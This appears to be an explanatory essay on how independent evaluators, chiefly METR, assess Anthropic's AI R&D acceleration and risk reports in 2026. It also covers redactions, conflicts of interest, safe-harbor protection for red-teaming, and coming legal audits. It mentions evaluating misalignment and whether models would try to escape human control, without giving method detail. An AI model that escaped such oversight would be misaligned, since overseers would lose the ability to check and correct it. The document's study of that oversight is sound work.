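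METR thinks AI assistance causes about 80% of the current acceleration, though it is much less sure of this than of the acceleration itself. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

Outsiders could easily have missed the change because, as Mowshowitz points out, the public models alone are consistent with a steady pace and a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models. The scores of unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend. He also reports that METR's Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so the result did not simply confirm what everyone at METR already believed.

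### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that redactions had taken place and state whether its findings depended on them. It also printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

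Anthropic's reason is plausible, but it could also cover evidence that is merely embarrassing, and readers cannot check where Anthropic drew the line.

METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to weigh it. Other experts might have read it differently. Independent scientists normally settle such questions by examining one another's data, but here they can only decide how much to trust METR.

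The assessment is also a weak test of whether METR would publish something that hurt Anthropic. It came out two weeks before the company's stock market listing, and investors may have welcomed the news that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are better evidence. In May, METR (2026) had found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. One fault was that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey whose sample size and questions made it poor evidence about the overall risk.

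### Two versions of the August risk report

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic told the public in August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR also read a private version, which gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

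METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. "Less than two" and "about two" both describe 1.97 accurately, but they leave different impressions. A reader of the public report would probably have concluded that Anthropic was safely below two, while the private report left the question open.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published this review, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed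 in current ones. The review may have influenced that decision, but the timing alone does not prove it.

### Terms that the company sets

METR has won better terms from Anthropic during 2026. Anthropic could have vetoed all of the October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it redacted nothing. It could remove only non-public information from the November assessment. Since October, six METR employees have had workspace and equipment in Anthropic's offices, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

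METR was unusually frank about the weaknesses of its earlier project with four companies. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could have left without the public finding out. METR also wrote that its work depends on good relations with companies, and that this affected its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

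METR stands by its conclusions, and any careful researcher leaves out weak and irrelevant claims. But a professor with no access to lose might have published the comparisons, which would have helped customers and legislators see which company was taking the greatest risks. The threat of losing access can therefore change a report even if no company mentions it.

Gyges also objects to Dario Amodei's comparison, in his September essay, of embedded evaluators to the officials who supervise banks from inside. A bank cannot send its supervisor away, but Anthropic can end METR's access. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside.

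Gyges is right that about 35 people cannot watch a company with thousands of employees. But they can investigate a narrow question, as METR did in November, and a company that does not know which question will come next has a reason to keep all its records accurate.

### Testing without permission

Researchers who do not want to depend on a company's goodwill can test its released products, but some useful tests break the terms of service. A researcher who tries to make a model explain how to build a weapon looks much like a criminal doing the same, and the company may close the researcher's account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue or suspend people who test their models in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly.

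American law gives outside evaluators only partial protection. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main anti-hacking law. This policy does not stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts. It also may not cover someone who tests a model for bias or dishonesty, which are not security flaws in the usual sense.

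University researchers can also grade companies on what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, led by researchers at Stanford, scores developers out of 100 on topics such as training data, compute and the effects of their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. Part of the fall may be because the researchers changed some of the questions and added companies. The index measures openness, not safety. Its main advantage is that a company refusing to cooperate gets a low score instead of dropping out unnoticed.

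### Audits required by law

Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, under a law signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law of its kind. The EU's AI Office was due to become the first regulator with binding powers over frontier AI on 2 August 2026, according to Founders Pledge. A developer cannot simply withdraw from such oversight if it dislikes the findings.

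Auditors also need agreed standards to check against. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. An accountant can check whether a company's cash matches its books, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to disprove. If auditors have to rely on private judgement, the public cannot tell a careful audit from a lenient one.

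If developers hire and pay their own auditors, as companies do for financial audits, the auditors will want to keep their clients. METR does not take money from AI companies, so it would have to do audits for free or change its policy. The work might then go to consulting firms, which have more staff but often sell other services to the same developers.

### Whether evaluators can replace academics

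Evaluators already do some of what one might hope independent academics would do. They know current models well and have seen evidence that professors without company ties are unlikely to see. They also speak in public. In September 2026, for example, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. A legislator who wanted an informed opinion from outside the industry could call on someone like him.

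But there are very few outside evaluators. AISI and METR together have perhaps 150 technical staff, while US universities employed about 12,000 AI researchers in 2020. Secrecy further reduces the number who can check any one finding. METR limits its most sensitive information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames (METR 2026). These rules protect the companies' secrets and get METR more access, but they also prevent most of its staff from checking their colleagues' work.

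Academics can help by testing evaluators' methods on open-weight models, where anyone can repeat the work, but they cannot tell whether METR interpreted Anthropic's redacted data correctly. A second team with METR's access could, especially if it had different funders and fewer friends at the company. Congress could also subpoena Anthropic for the evidence, as the journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed with Mowshowitz's support, although legislators would need their own experts to explain it.
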